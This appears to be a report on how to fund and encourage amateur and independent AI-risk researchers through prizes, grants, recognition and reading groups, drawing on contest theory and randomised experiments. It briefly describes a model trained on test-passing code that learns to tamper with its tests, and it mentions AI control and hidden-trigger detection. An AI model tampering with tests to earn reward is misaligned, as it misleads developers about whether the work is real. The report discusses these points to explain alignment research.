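# Funding amateur and part-time researchers on AI risk: prizes, recognition and reading groups

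## Who amateur AI-risk researchers are and how they can be supported

AI alignment research is work on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, adds in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. For example, a company that wants working software might train a model by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same reward. Alignment researchers study how such gaps between intention and behaviour arise, how to detect them, and how to limit the damage from a system that still has them. Some prove theorems about idealised agents, while others run experiments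 on language models or try to work out what a model's internal computations are doing (interpretability). "AI safety" is a wider term that also covers misuse, security and public policy, and most figures on people and money are for AI safety as a whole.

For a long time there were almost no jobs in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, lists only two technical organisations founded before 2010, the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2000) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005). Its model implied about 50 full-time researchers in 2015, but a reader who remembered that year guessed at most 30, and the survey's author agreed that 50 was too high. Most other people who cared about the problem had to work on it without a salary.

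Amateurs could work on AI risk because many of the early questions were conceptual and needed neither a laboratory nor a computing cluster. Public forums, first LessWrong and later the Alignment Forum, also let people with no affiliation present arguments to the field's few specialists. People still share work this way, although jobs in the field are no longer scarce. The 2025 survey, for example, is a forum post, and when a commenter noticed that it listed an organisation twice, the author agreed to delete the duplicate.

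### Amateur, part-time, independent

An amateur researcher, skilled or not, does research without earning their main living from it. An independent researcher does research outside any university, company or institute, with or without pay. "Part-time" refers only to the hours. A programmer who writes about alignment in the evenings is all three. Someone living on a six-month grant is independent but not an amateur. A lecturer who divides a salaried week between teaching and alignment research is part-time, but neither amateur nor independent.

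Funders use "independent" more loosely. In OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the word describes research done outside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. A professor with a large research group is independent by this definition, so a fund for "independent research" may offer little money to researchers who have no institution.

### Attracting newcomers, or backing people already at work

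People who want more alignment research have tried to attract outsiders with prizes. Sponsors announce an inducement prize in advance to get a specified piece of work done, and they give a recognition prize mainly to honour good work that already exists. Recognition can also come without money, as public praise from a respected researcher or detailed comments on a draft. Comments also help someone with no colleagues in the field, since a specialist can point out that others tried the idea years ago. Joining a reading group is less demanding for a newcomer. The group works through a syllabus over several weeks, usually with a facilitator. The immediate result is better-informed participants, so the value for research depends on what they do afterwards.

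The alternative is to spend the same money and attention on people who already do the work, by giving them a stipend that lets them drop a day of paid employment, computing credits, or an hour a week with an experienced researcher. The case for it rests on a guess that able, interested people without research funding greatly outnumber those who have it, and that small sums would free a lot of their time. Mentored programmes, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a fixed term, fall in between. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, one of these programmes, says that it stresses "acceleration over conversion" because producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of the training has to happen by apprenticeship.

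If Kidd is right, publicity can achieve only as much as mentors' time allows. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise juniors keeps promising candidates out. A contest adds to the queue for those supervisors if it attracts a hundred beginners, but not if it finds five people who can already work alone, which may even save mentors some searching. Much of the disagreement about prizes comes from sponsors' different expectations about which kind of entrant they will attract.

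### Push funding, pull funding and additionality

Push funding, such as a grant or stipend, is paid before the work is done. *Regranting in 2026* describes a small example from regranting, in which donors give individuals a budget and let them choose the recipients. In July 2023 two regrantors, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been an independent researcher for six months, to support six more. Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability, and worked with Google DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at AISI. The example was selected as a success for a piece about the merits of regranting, which includes no failures for comparison.

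Pull funding pays only for results, after the work is done. In the AI Alignment Prize of 2017 to 2019, for example, authors entered finished pieces and the judges paid for the ones they liked best. This puts the risk on the researcher. An entrant can work for months and win nothing, which is hardest on people who have rent to pay and no salary. Bloom's donors took the risk themselves, and would have lost $25,000 if the six months of work had produced nothing.

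Additionality is the part of the work that would not have happened without the scheme. AISI wrote it into a condition for its Challenge Fund, a programme that opened in March 2025: according to AISI's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The arithmetic is simple and often unkind to the funder. Suppose a $10,000 prize brings in 20 useful entries, and the authors would have written 15 of them anyway. The additionality is five entries, and each has cost $2,000, where dividing the prize by all 20 would suggest $500. In general:

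cost per additional piece = cost of the scheme ÷ (useful work with it − useful work without it)

Only the last term is hard to observe, and nobody observed it in Bloom's case. He had started without the grant. If he hadn't received it, he might have carried on anyway, continued at half the pace, or taken a job elsewhere.

### The paid routes in 2025 and 2026

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the best current headcount. Its author estimated that 67 active technical organisations had about 600 full-time equivalents (two people at half time make one), with another 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The 2022 figures were 300 and 100. The estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, though the author calls the final step for each organisation an intuitive guess. They are probably low. One reader noted that the figures for past years had all been revised upwards,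 and inferred that the present count might be short by 50 to 100%. The author attributed the revisions partly to a longer list of organisations and a cruder model of their growth. More importantly for this report, the survey counts staff at organisations, so it leaves out almost everyone who works unpaid and alone.

Funding has grown too, mostly in large grants. Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. The best-documented open competition is the Alignment Project, which AISI leads for a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and OpenAI and others added more. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000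 to £1 million.

The official documents conflict on whether an unaffiliated person could apply. AISI's *How to apply* opened the competition to any university, start-up, non-profit or "independent team" worldwide. The listing on the government's grants website, also called *The Alignment Project*, welcomed applications from "everyone", including people just beginning to explore the subject, but named three eligible kinds of applicant, all of them organisations. The detailed rules, in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), required a lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which ruled out most PhD students as leads. Yet the same document includes answers from an August 2025 webinar in which AISI said that independent researchers were welcome and that it would usually pair them with a sponsoring organisation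 to receive and manage the money.

An unaffiliated person could apply but would normally need a host to hold the grant. The other conditions favoured people with a track record. AISI told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field, so the "everyone" in the listing was probably meant to invite established researchers from other disciplines. Grants did not cover training. The scheme chose projects in advance, as push funding does, but it paid monthly in arrears against milestones, which is closer to pull funding. A person without savings would therefore depend on the host to cover costs until each payment arrived. Grants could pay part-time staff, and a host could bring in individual consultants as collaborators, so an amateur with a useful skill might have found it easier to join someone else's grant than to win their own.

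AISI reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the applications. The three projects it chose to describe belong to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), an announcement from a Canadian research institute, lists four more, all led by university researchers and each given $165,000 for one year. Independent researchers may lead some of the other 53 projects, but these seven give a fair idea of whom the programme suits.

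AISI has now closed applications for this route and says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects further academic grants. In February 2026 the British government had still expected a second round (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). AISI's Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project to academic institutions and non-profits.

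For individuals, the more important change may be in small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations that has long made grants to individual researchers, is closing. Its managers say in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that about $2.8 million will go to existing applications and longtermist projects (those aimed at the far future) and about $0.9 million to a new fund for AI safety. One reason they give for closing is that the fund had few peers when it began in 2017 and now has several. Those peers may not want to handle a $10,000 request from a stranger, however. *Find funding fast* quotes the organisers of a new directory of donation opportunities, who think that a few large funds distribute most of the money privately and that smaller grants get the least attention.

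### Creating contributors, finding them, or paying them anyway

When a scheme ends with good research from an unknown author, it may have done any of three things. It may have given the author skill or interest they lacked. The author may already have had the ability, and the scheme may have drawn them to the subject or brought them to the notice of potential employers. Or it may have paid for work the author would have posted on a forum anyway. A list of winners doesn't show which of these happened, because each case ends with a good entry and a payment.

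The cleanest way to test whether a contest produces extra work is a randomised experiment. Suppose organisers identify 400 people who might enter, invite a random half, and exclude the others. A year later, judges who do not know who was invited count the useful work from both halves. They include work outside the contest, because an entrant may have set aside another alignment project to take part. If they find 30 pieces from the invited half and 22 from the rest, the contest's additionality is eight pieces, and the other 22 would have appeared anyway.

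To tell whether the contest created or found the researchers behind the eight additional pieces, the organisers need a measure of ability from before the contest, such as a graded work sample. Suppose that among people with strong samples, the invited half produced 24 pieces and the uninvited half 18, and that among people with weak samples the figures were six and four. Then six of the eight additional pieces came from people who were already capable, which suggests that the contest found them. The other two might come from researchers the contest created. A second work sample would help to check this, because the invited beginners must have improved more than the uninvited ones for the contest to have created researchers.

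The numbers are so small that a gap of 30 to 22 could easily be chance, if each piece has a different author. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would need about 1,100 people in each group, which is roughly how many people the whole field employs.

Weaker evidence is easier to get. Organisers who cannot keep a public prize secret can randomly vary its size, or the amount of feedback they offer, and compare participants who would have joined without the extra inducement with those who joined only because of it. Funders can follow the applicants they narrowly turned down. The Alignment Project has about 40 shortlisted proposals that it did not fund, and the number that went ahead anyway would roughly indicate how much of the funded work would not have happened without the grants. Tracking what people do two or three years after the money stops would show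 whether a scheme produced continuing contributors or people who entered once. Asking recipients whether they would have done the work anyway is the easiest method but the least reliable, because anyone who hopes for a second grant has a reason to say no.

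## What theory predicts about prizes, praise and unpaid work

Economists usually start analysing prizes with a contest in which all entrants have equal ability and care only about money. Neither assumption fits amateur researchers well, but this simple case still gives a sponsor figures to compare with the cost of a grant. It is also a starting point for working out what changes when entrants differ in ability, lack savings or enjoy the work.

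### Equal entrants and one prize

Suppose n people compete for a single prize of V dollars, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total work done. Someone who does $300 worth of work in a contest that attracts $3,000 worth in total has a 10% chance. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this type of contest, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the results economists have since derived from it.

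An entrant who does x dollars of work, against rivals who do Y dollars between them, can expect to gain

V × x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar of work raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². It is worth doing as long as V × Y/(x + Y)² is greater than 1. Identical entrants all stop at the same point, where Y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Each entrant's expected winnings, minus the cost of the work, are V/n². The table shows this amount for three contests of a realistic size for AI risk.

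| Prize | Entrants | Work by each entrant | Hours at $30 | Work by all entrants | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 40 | $366 | 12 | $14,625 | $9 |
| $15,000 | 10 | $1,350 | 45 | $13,500 | $150 |
| $20,000 | 10 | $1,800 | 60 | $18,000 | $200 |

The number of entrants matters more here than the size of the prize. With ten entrants, cutting the prize from $20,000 to $15,000 lowers each person's work by a quarter. Adding 30 more entrants then lowers what remains by almost three quarters. A sponsor who wanted $1,800 of work from each of 40 people would have to offer about $74,000.

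Total work, on the other hand, hardly changes with the number of entrants, and the value of the time they spend approaches the value of the prize. With push funding, a $15,000 grant pays one researcher for 500 hours at $30 an hour. A $15,000 prize with 40 entrants attracts about 488 hours, or about 12 from each. That may work well if an outsider can answer the question in a weekend, but if the problem takes a month to understand, none of the 40 will get that far.

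Corchón also covers contests between unequal entrants, in which people who put a low value on their time can drive out everyone else. Suppose an engineer is thinking of joining a contest with ten students who value their time at $15 an hour. If she is no more productive than they are, she should enter only if she values her time at less than $16.67 an hour. If she values it at $100, she has to be more than six times as productive as a student for entering to make sense. Real entrants don't know their rivals this precisely, but a cash prize will generally appeal most to people with few better-paid uses for their evenings. Some of them may be excellent researchers, but the value they put on their time doesn't show whether they are.

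### When a large field is worth having

A sponsor who will use only the best entry has little reason to care about the average, and the best of 40 entries is likely to be better than the best of ten. How much better depends on how quality is distributed. If it follows an exponential distribution, in which each equal step up in quality is rarer by the same factor, the expected quality of the best of n entries is the average multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That is 2.93 times the average for ten entries and 4.28 times for 40, so going from ten entries to 40 raises the expected quality of the best one by 46%.

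Research may have more extreme outliers than this. If quality follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, doubling any quality threshold cuts the number of entries above it to a quarter. The best of ten entries is then expected to be 2.8 times as good as the average entry, and the best of 40 about 5.6 times, so quadrupling the number of entries roughly doubles the expected quality of the winner.

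Both ratios hold only if people write equally good entries in either contest, but in the Tullock model each of 40 entrants does about a quarter as much work as each of ten. With a $15,000 prize, a rough correction for this can reverse the result. If quality rises in proportion to work, the best of 40 entries is 40% as good as the best of ten in the exponential case and 54% as good in the Pareto case. If doubling the quality takes four times the work, the figures are 76% and 103%. The larger contest therefore breaks even only when outliers are extreme and extra hours add little.

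Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, reach a more favourable conclusion about crowds, partly because extra effort loses its value faster in their model. They give the sponsor a payoff that mixes the quality of the best entry with the average quality of all entries, and then distinguish contests by what makes an entry good:

- In an ideation project, such as designing a new type of binder, entrants are equally able and cannot predict the sponsor's taste. If the sponsor cares only about the best entry, open entry is always the best policy, because more entrants means more guesses at what the sponsor will like.
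- In a trial-and-error project, entrants know the goal but have to test many possible solutions. Open entry is again best for such a sponsor. Each person runs fewer trials in a larger field, but the field as a whole runs more.
- In an expertise-based project, the result depends on what entrants already know and how hard they work. Open entry pays if expertise varies enough compared with the return on effort. In the case that Terwiesch and Xu solve, the coefficient for the spread of expertise must be at least half the coefficient for effort.

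Essay contests on alignment are closest to ideation, since entrants often have to guess what the judges will find persuasive. A contest to find a hidden trigger in a tampered model is mostly trial and error, although expertise also helps.

In *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, Körpeoğlu and Cho found mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's analysis of expertise-based projects. Terwiesch and Xu had concluded that every entrant works less as more people enter. In the corrected model, some highly expert entrants work harder, because they probably have to beat a stronger runner-up. Open entry is therefore worthwhile more often than Terwiesch and Xu claimed. In one of Körpeoğlu and Cho's examples, it is worthwhile when the spread of expertise is only 0.3 times the return on effort.

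Terwiesch and Xu found that open entry was not the best policy in any type of project for a sponsor who cares about average quality. Körpeoğlu and Cho's correction allows exceptions where expertise matters, but wanting the best entry is still different from wanting a high average. A sponsor who wants one new idea can ignore 39 weak essays, but one who hopes a contest will train 40 future researchers has to consider what every entrant learns, and 12 hours of work is little training.

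Contests with many entrants also take up other people's time. Erich Grunewald estimated that a 2022 prize for proposals of new causes for philanthropy, which had about 143 entries, took about two years of full-time work. He guessed that each entry took 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge. He stressed that these were off-the-cuff figures, and other readers thought so many perspectives were worth two years of work. In AI safety, judges' time is probably scarcer than entrants' time, since the people qualified to judge are often the senior researchers whom newcomers need as mentors.

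Terwiesch and Xu suggest combining a wide search with serious effort by holding an open first round that demands little, then a closed second round for the best few. If five finalists compete for $15,000, the simple formula gives $2,400 of work each, or 80 hours, compared with 12 hours each in an open field of 40.

Theorists disagree about whether to divide the prize money. Terwiesch and Xu find that a single prize draws the most effort in ideation and trial-and-error projects. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, confirm this for contests where luck rarely produces extreme results. Where luck often produces them, the gap between first and second place tends to be large, so a little more work is unlikely to close it. The gaps lower down are smaller, so rewards for those places give people more reason to work. For some heavy-tailed distributions, including power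 laws, total effort is highest when everyone except the last-placed entrant gets a prize. A sponsor who turns to a crowd for its extreme outliers therefore has a reason to divide the prize, at least if the aim is more work overall.

### One entrant's sum

A researcher can weigh a prize against the wages she gives up to compete for it. If she could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, spending a month, or 160 hours, on an entry costs her $4,800. A $5,000 prize repays that only if she has at least a 96% chance of winning. An entry that takes 25 hours costs her $750 and needs a 15% chance. Among 40 equal entrants her chance is 2.5%, so the prize is worth $125 to her on average, or about four hours of work.

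The answer changes if she has already done the work. Someone with a finished forum post on the right subject might need only an hour to submit it, and a 0.6% chance of winning $5,000 is worth $30 on average, which is enough to justify that hour. A modest prize therefore most easily attracts people who have already done the work for other reasons.

Winning can also be worth more than the prize money. If she expects a win to add $10,000 to her future earnings, she needs a 32% chance of winning to justify the month of work, instead of 96%. This helps to explain why people enter contests even when the expected prize money is worth less than their time. It also means a prize is worth more to someone who wants a job in the field than to an amateur who is happy in another career.

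A risk-averse entrant needs better odds, especially if she has little money. Suppose the prize is $20,000 and the entry still costs $4,800. Someone indifferent to risk would enter with a 24% chance of winning. A common way to represent caution is to assume that losing half your wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. On that assumption, a person with $100,000 needs a 26% chance, a person with $10,000 needs 41%, and a person with $5,000 needs 70%, because losing would leave her with $200. Someone who cannot cover a month's rent cannot enter at any odds, so the contest selects for savings as well as ability.

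In Corchón's model, vague judging attracts more entrants but reduces the work each one does. The formulas include an exponent for how strongly work affects the chance of winning, and vaguer judging lowers it. At 1, chances are proportional to work, as in the table above, and at 0 the contest is a lottery. Suppose the prize is $20,000 and people enter until the expected profit falls to $200, the amount they could gain by doing something else. With an exponent of 1, ten people enter and do $1,800 of work each. With an exponent of 0.5, about 51 people enter and do $192 each, and total work falls from $18,000 to about $9,800. A sponsor might mistake the increase in entries for success. The model leaves out people who don't enter because they are unsure what the judges want, so the actual number of entries could rise or fall. The prediction of less work per entry is more secure, and Terwiesch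 and Xu reach the same conclusion about contests in which the sponsor's taste is hard to predict.

Most of these problems appear in a list by Peter Wildeford, who wrote it when several organisations connected with effective altruism were launching prizes. Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, gives five ways in which a prize can go wrong:

- The prize is too small to make entering worthwhile on average.
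- The average return is good, but people reasonably avoid gambling with their own finances.
- Entrants don't have the money to support themselves until the prize is awarded.
- Sponsors think that they have explained what they want when they haven't, and people waste time on the wrong thing.
- An entrant does good work, but the judges assess it differently from how the entrant expected.

To address these problems, Wildeford recommended that organisers calculate the expected value for an entrant before setting the prize, and be willing to increase it. They could also offer start-up money to promising teams, pay for intermediate milestones, give many small awards, and spend much more time deciding and explaining how they will judge. Start-up money brings back the selection problem that prizes were meant to avoid, because someone must decide which teams are promising. Wildeford did not think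 that prizes were bound to fail, and noted that several of that year's contests seemed to be going well.

One reader, Emrik, disagreed about clear criteria and preferred a contest for "the best forum post" to one with detailed conditions, since people may already have valuable ideas that don't fit the sponsor's categories. Open criteria can bring out these existing ideas, but someone deciding whether to start a month of new work needs to know what will count.

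### Interest, payment and praise

So far this section has treated work only as a burden. But many amateurs do alignment research because they find it absorbing or think it important, and psychologists and economists have several theories of how payment might affect those motives.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan assume that people enjoy an activity more when they feel that they chose it and are good at it. A reward can weaken their interest if it feels like control, or strengthen it if it feels like a sign that they are doing well. Deci and Ryan predict the most harm when the activity is already interesting and people expect a tangible reward that they receive only for doing the task or doing it well. A dull activity has no interest to lose. An unexpected reward should do little harm, because nobody was working for it. Praise should help if it is sincere and specific, but not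 if it sounds like an instruction to keep performing.

Inducement prizes meet most of the conditions for harm, because sponsors announce them in advance, pay for results and choose the topic. Recognition prizes meet fewer, provided that people don't start work with the award in mind. A stipend that doesn't depend on particular results should also be fairly safe. Detailed comments from a specialist are close to ideal, because the author learns what was good and remains free to choose what to do next.

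The economist Bruno Frey combined this psychology with the ordinary effect of prices. In his account, payment gives people a reason to work more but may also make them less willing to work for its own sake, so they may do more or less work overall. Small payments are the most likely to reduce work, because they can weaken this willingness while adding little incentive. Frey expects payment to weaken it when people feel that the payer is controlling them, and to strengthen it when the payment seems to acknowledge what they do.

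The effect on unpaid research could be large even if few people respond to it. Imagine 30 amateurs who each work ten hours a month, and a one-off contest that brings in 20 newcomers for 12 hours each. The contest adds 240 hours. If the regulars then lose some enthusiasm and each work one hour less a month, the loss cancels the gain in eight months. Self-selected participants have much more interest to lose than induced participants, who came only for the money. A sponsor who counts entries would see the newcomers' work but miss the decline among the regulars.

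The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain similar effects without assuming that payment changes anyone's tastes. In their 2003 model, the person offering the reward knows something that the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant the task is or how likely the worker is to succeed. A generous bonus then suggests that the task is worse than it looks, or that the employer doubts the worker's ability or drive. This effect requires a better-informed sponsor and a worker who draws conclusions from the offer. A newcomer who knows little about alignment might wonder why anyone has to pay for essays about it, while someone who has worked on it for three years has less to infer. But newcomers could also take the prize as a sign that serious people consider the problem important.

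In Bénabou and Tirole's second model, from 2006, people do useful things partly to appear generous or public-spirited, and payment makes observers less sure of their motives. Payment reduces the reputational benefit most when the act is public and the audience cares about motives, as on a forum where unpaid effort earns respect. Public honours don't make the winner look greedy, but a very conspicuous award can make people suspect that the winner wanted attention.

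Awards work mainly through status. Employers and colleagues can take a medal from respected judges as a sign that its holder does good work, and Frey argues that it also expresses appreciation in a way that money doesn't. Its value depends on who gives it and how few people receive it. If organisers honour all 40 entrants, employers can't tell from the award whose work is good. Feedback stays just as useful to one person when others receive it too, so it is limited only by the specialist's time.

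People can also lose status by entering a public contest. Kirsten, a reader of Wildeford's list, wrote that the fear of publishing something poor outweighed the chance of winning, and that she was more likely to enter when few people would see her work. Another reader, Jakob, pointed out that the chance of recognition might be the main attraction for people with little reputation yet. If both reactions are common, a public contest will attract unknown entrants and discourage some established ones. That is useful for finding new people, but it may disappoint a sponsor who wants the strongest possible entry.

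The conditions in all these theories are loose enough to fit many outcomes after the fact, so the theories' value depends on randomised experiments that vary payment and praise separately.

### Pull funding in AI safety

*10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a guide from Challenge Works, which designs and runs prizes, explains the general economic case for them. A grant-maker has to guess which applicant is most capable, whereas a prize lets people who think they can solve the problem put themselves forward. The guide also summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, in which competitors duplicate each other's work, hide intermediate results and may together spend more than the solution is worth. In the 40-entrant contest above, a sponsor who uses only the winning entry gets $366 of useful work out of $14,625.

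In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney applies this reasoning to AI safety. He favours prizes where funders cannot predict who will win, since otherwise they could fund that person in advance. He also says a solution should be much easier to check than to produce, as with a mathematical proof. His third condition is publicity, because a prize that brings fame can draw more effort than the cash alone would justify.

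Delaney has more arguments against prizes. They attract publicity, which is unwelcome in sensitive areas. Competitors have a reason to keep early results, failed attempts and useful software to themselves, and several teams may build the same thing. Some capable people are too poor or too cautious to work for an uncertain reward. If the target is badly defined, entrants may satisfy its wording but miss its purpose, and even a well-defined target can draw them away from more important research. Letting experts choose the winners avoids a rigid target, but it takes up the experts' time and encourages entrants to write what they like to hear. He suggests prizes for partial results, on condition that winners share those results, and a mixture of push and pull funding for people without savings.

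The case for prizes varies by subject. Delaney thinks they suit methods for verifying how computing hardware is being used, because funders can describe what they need in technical detail. He expects them to work less well for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, though a benchmark might provide a usable target. In interpretability, solutions to some problems are easy to check, but a prize could commit people to an approach that the field soon abandons. He doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment closely enough for a detailed technical prize, and he thinks policy work is too subjective. His analysis therefore implies that prizes are least suited to conceptual and policy writing, the work amateurs are most likely to submit.

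He adds some arguments particular to AI. More advanced systems may later help judge entries, which would save scarce expert time now. Employees of AI companies could endow a prize and let outside judges award it, so researchers would worry less about how it looks to accept their money. Donors whose investments are growing quickly could also gain by paying later, and he writes that very high returns could more than double what the money achieves.

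A reader replied that entrants discount future money too. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today, and the funder gains nothing by waiting. This is correct for entrants who can invest as profitably as the funder, but most amateurs probably can't. Suppose the funder can double its money in a year while the researcher's savings earn 4%. The researcher values $104,000 next year as much as $100,000 now, and the funder can provide it by setting aside $52,000 today. If the researcher has to borrow at 25% to get through the year, the prize must rise to $125,000, and the funder must set aside $62,500. Delay saves money in both cases, but it saves less when entrants are poorer, and these figures leave out the entrants' risk of losing. The saving also depends on investments that might fall before the prize is due. Delaney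 himself says the money should sit in a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy.

Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, *AI safety prizes* by OscarD (2026), Austin argued that supporters of prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants. He said organisers have to approach likely candidates, make it easy to take part and give fast feedback. He thought a large pot of money was much less important, citing a book-review contest that was good at finding writers and some far better-funded essay prizes that had disappointed him. He also liked the idea of a yearly award for the best work in AI safety, with prestige as the main reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help a new award gain prestige.

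Another proposal tries to make new research easier to judge by waiting. A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a "Rolling Hindsight" prize, in which ten successive juries would judge each year's contributions, one jury a year for ten years, and each would award $10 million. Covering ten years of contributions would take $1 billion. Later juries should judge better because they will know which ideas proved useful. But the delay makes entrants worse off, since someone who gives up paid work in the first year may wait until the eleventh for the last jury to recognize their contribution.

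## Randomised experiments on prizes, awards and encouragement

### Paying people to sign up

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2018), in *Can Innovators be Created?*, came close to testing directly whether a contest can make useful contributors out of people who didn't want to enter. In 2017 they ran a contest for engineering and computer science undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. Entrants had about 15 weeks to design an app that helps people fall asleep faster, and the best three would win $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000. After two months of emails and two information sessions, 103 of the 3,445 eligible students had signed up. The researchers then picked 1,000 of the others at random, choosing extra women so that they made up half the sample, and offered each a $100 gift card to join within another week. Only 87 accepted, though joining just meant putting their names on a list and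 agreeing to receive emails.

The first 103 students were self-selected and the other 87 were induced. The organisers also gave the self-selected students $100 after they had signed up, so that the money would not give either group an advantage.

The induced students appeared less well prepared. About 61% of them studied computer science or electrical engineering, compared with 79% of the self-selected students, and their grades were slightly lower. Only 17 of the 190 students submitted anything, even counting the unfinished plans and mock-ups that the rules allowed. The self-selected students submitted at a rate of 9.6% and the induced students at 8.1%. Judges from the technology industry ranked the entries from 1 to 7 (best). Self-selected students averaged 4.0 and induced students 3.3, a gap that could easily be chance with so few entries (p = 0.38).

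Graff Zivin and Lyons's experiment is too small to support their conclusion that innovators can be created, at least on average. They estimate that induced students submitted 1.7 percentage points less often than self-selected students, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points less often to 6.5 points more often. Fewer than 10% of the self-selected students submitted, so the induced students' true rate could be close to zero or two-thirds higher than the self-selected students' rate. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the submission rate from 10% to 5% would need about 435 people in each group.

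It is also unclear who the 87 were. Graff Zivin and Lyons randomised the offer, but students sorted themselves into the two groups, which may differ in ways the sign-up survey didn't measure. The email also combined the $100 with a later deadline and a statement that the student had been selected for an "invitation-only opportunity". In a survey after the contest, some induced students said they hadn't known about it before, while many others had thought they lacked the time or ability. For some of them, the reminder may therefore have mattered more than the money.

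The offer did, however, produce seven extra entries from the induced students, who would not have taken part without it because the original deadline had passed. The induced students' gift cards cost $8,700, or about $1,240 per extra entry. Including the self-selected students' cards raises this to about $2,700.

Graff Zivin and Lyons also split the students by grades, scoring each entry by its ranking and giving a zero to anyone who didn't submit. Among students with below-median grades, the induced ones scored 0.48 lower than the self-selected ones (standard error 0.26). Among those with better grades, the induced students scored about 0.10 higher. Graff Zivin and Lyons therefore suggest offering inducements mainly to students with good grades. But self-selected students with low grades did best of all, and they may have known something about their ability that their grades didn't reflect.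 If that is right, a sponsor might look at credentials when deciding whom to pay to enter, but shouldn't use them to turn volunteers away. With 17 entries spread over four groups, a couple of good apps could account for the whole pattern.

The experiment also tested encouragement. During the contest, a random half of each group received four emails saying that the organisers were happy to have them, that the work would help their careers, and that a solution could have real social value. About 7% of the encouraged students submitted, compared with 10% of the rest, an estimated difference of 2.8 points (standard error again 4.2). Encouragement appeared to help students with low grades and harm those with high grades. The gap between the two effects was 0.83 on the combined score (standard error 0.34). This is stronger evidence than the result for inducement, but it rests on the same 17 entries.

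The emails may have done harm because they also told students how many weeks were left. Among survey respondents who hadn't submitted, those who received the emails were 27 percentage points more likely to blame a lack of time (standard error 12). Graff Zivin and Lyons suggest that the reminders made busy students think about the hours they would need, though they also mention that encouragement may have weakened the students' own interest. Everyone in the encouraged half got the same messages, none of which commented on the student's app, so this experiment can't show whether detailed comments on a draft work.

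### One large prize or ten smaller ones

The same researchers, Graff Zivin and Lyons, later tested how to divide the prize money in a contest they ran with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific in Baja California, Mexico (*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, 2021). The contest attracted 184 people, including the company's staff, employees of other technology firms and students. Of these, 93 competed alone and 91 formed 39 teams. They had 54 hours to develop software to help small clinics and laboratories access good medical equipment.

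Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned each individual or team to one of two contests, each with $15,000 in prizes. One gave the full amount to the winner. The other divided it among the top ten entries, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth to tenth.

| Outcome | One prize | Ten prizes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 33% | 30% | 0.71 |
| Average rank for overall quality | 2.74 | 2.43 | 0.23 |
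| Average rank for novelty | 3.21 | 2.61 | 0.04 |

Higher ranks are better. The single prize produced more novel entries, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 1.2. It did not clearly improve functionality, ease of use, range of uses or how well the software met the challenge, which judges also scored. Graff Zivin and Lyons had expected an effect on novelty before they ran the contest, which makes the result more believable than if they had picked it out of the five measures afterwards, but it is based on only 42 entries.

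With a single prize, teams were 23 percentage points more likely to submit (standard error 16), and people working alone were 6 points less likely (standard error 8). Both differences could be due to chance. These results give an organiser who expects mostly solo amateurs no reason to think a single prize will bring in more submissions.

The entrants also signed up before learning how the prizes would be divided. The experiment therefore measured how people behave after committing to a weekend of work, and some of them might not have signed up if the organisers had announced a single prize beforehand. Most participants, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, said they preferred several prizes.

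Dividing the money worked better in an experiment with much smaller stakes. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Creativity Contest* reports that researchers recruited people through an online labour market and asked them to suggest improvements related to their jobs. Some competed for one prize of $100 and others for ten prizes of $10, and the ten prizes drew more ideas. The two results are compatible. Someone who already has a suggestion needs only a few minutes to write it down, so a fair chance of $10 may be enough. Building something unusual over a weekend is a gamble that may make sense only if first place pays well. Drugov and Ryvkin's theoretical case for many prizes in fields with extreme outliers concerned total effort, and the Mexican contest found no clear difference in how many people finished.

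### Cash, choice and stronger rivals

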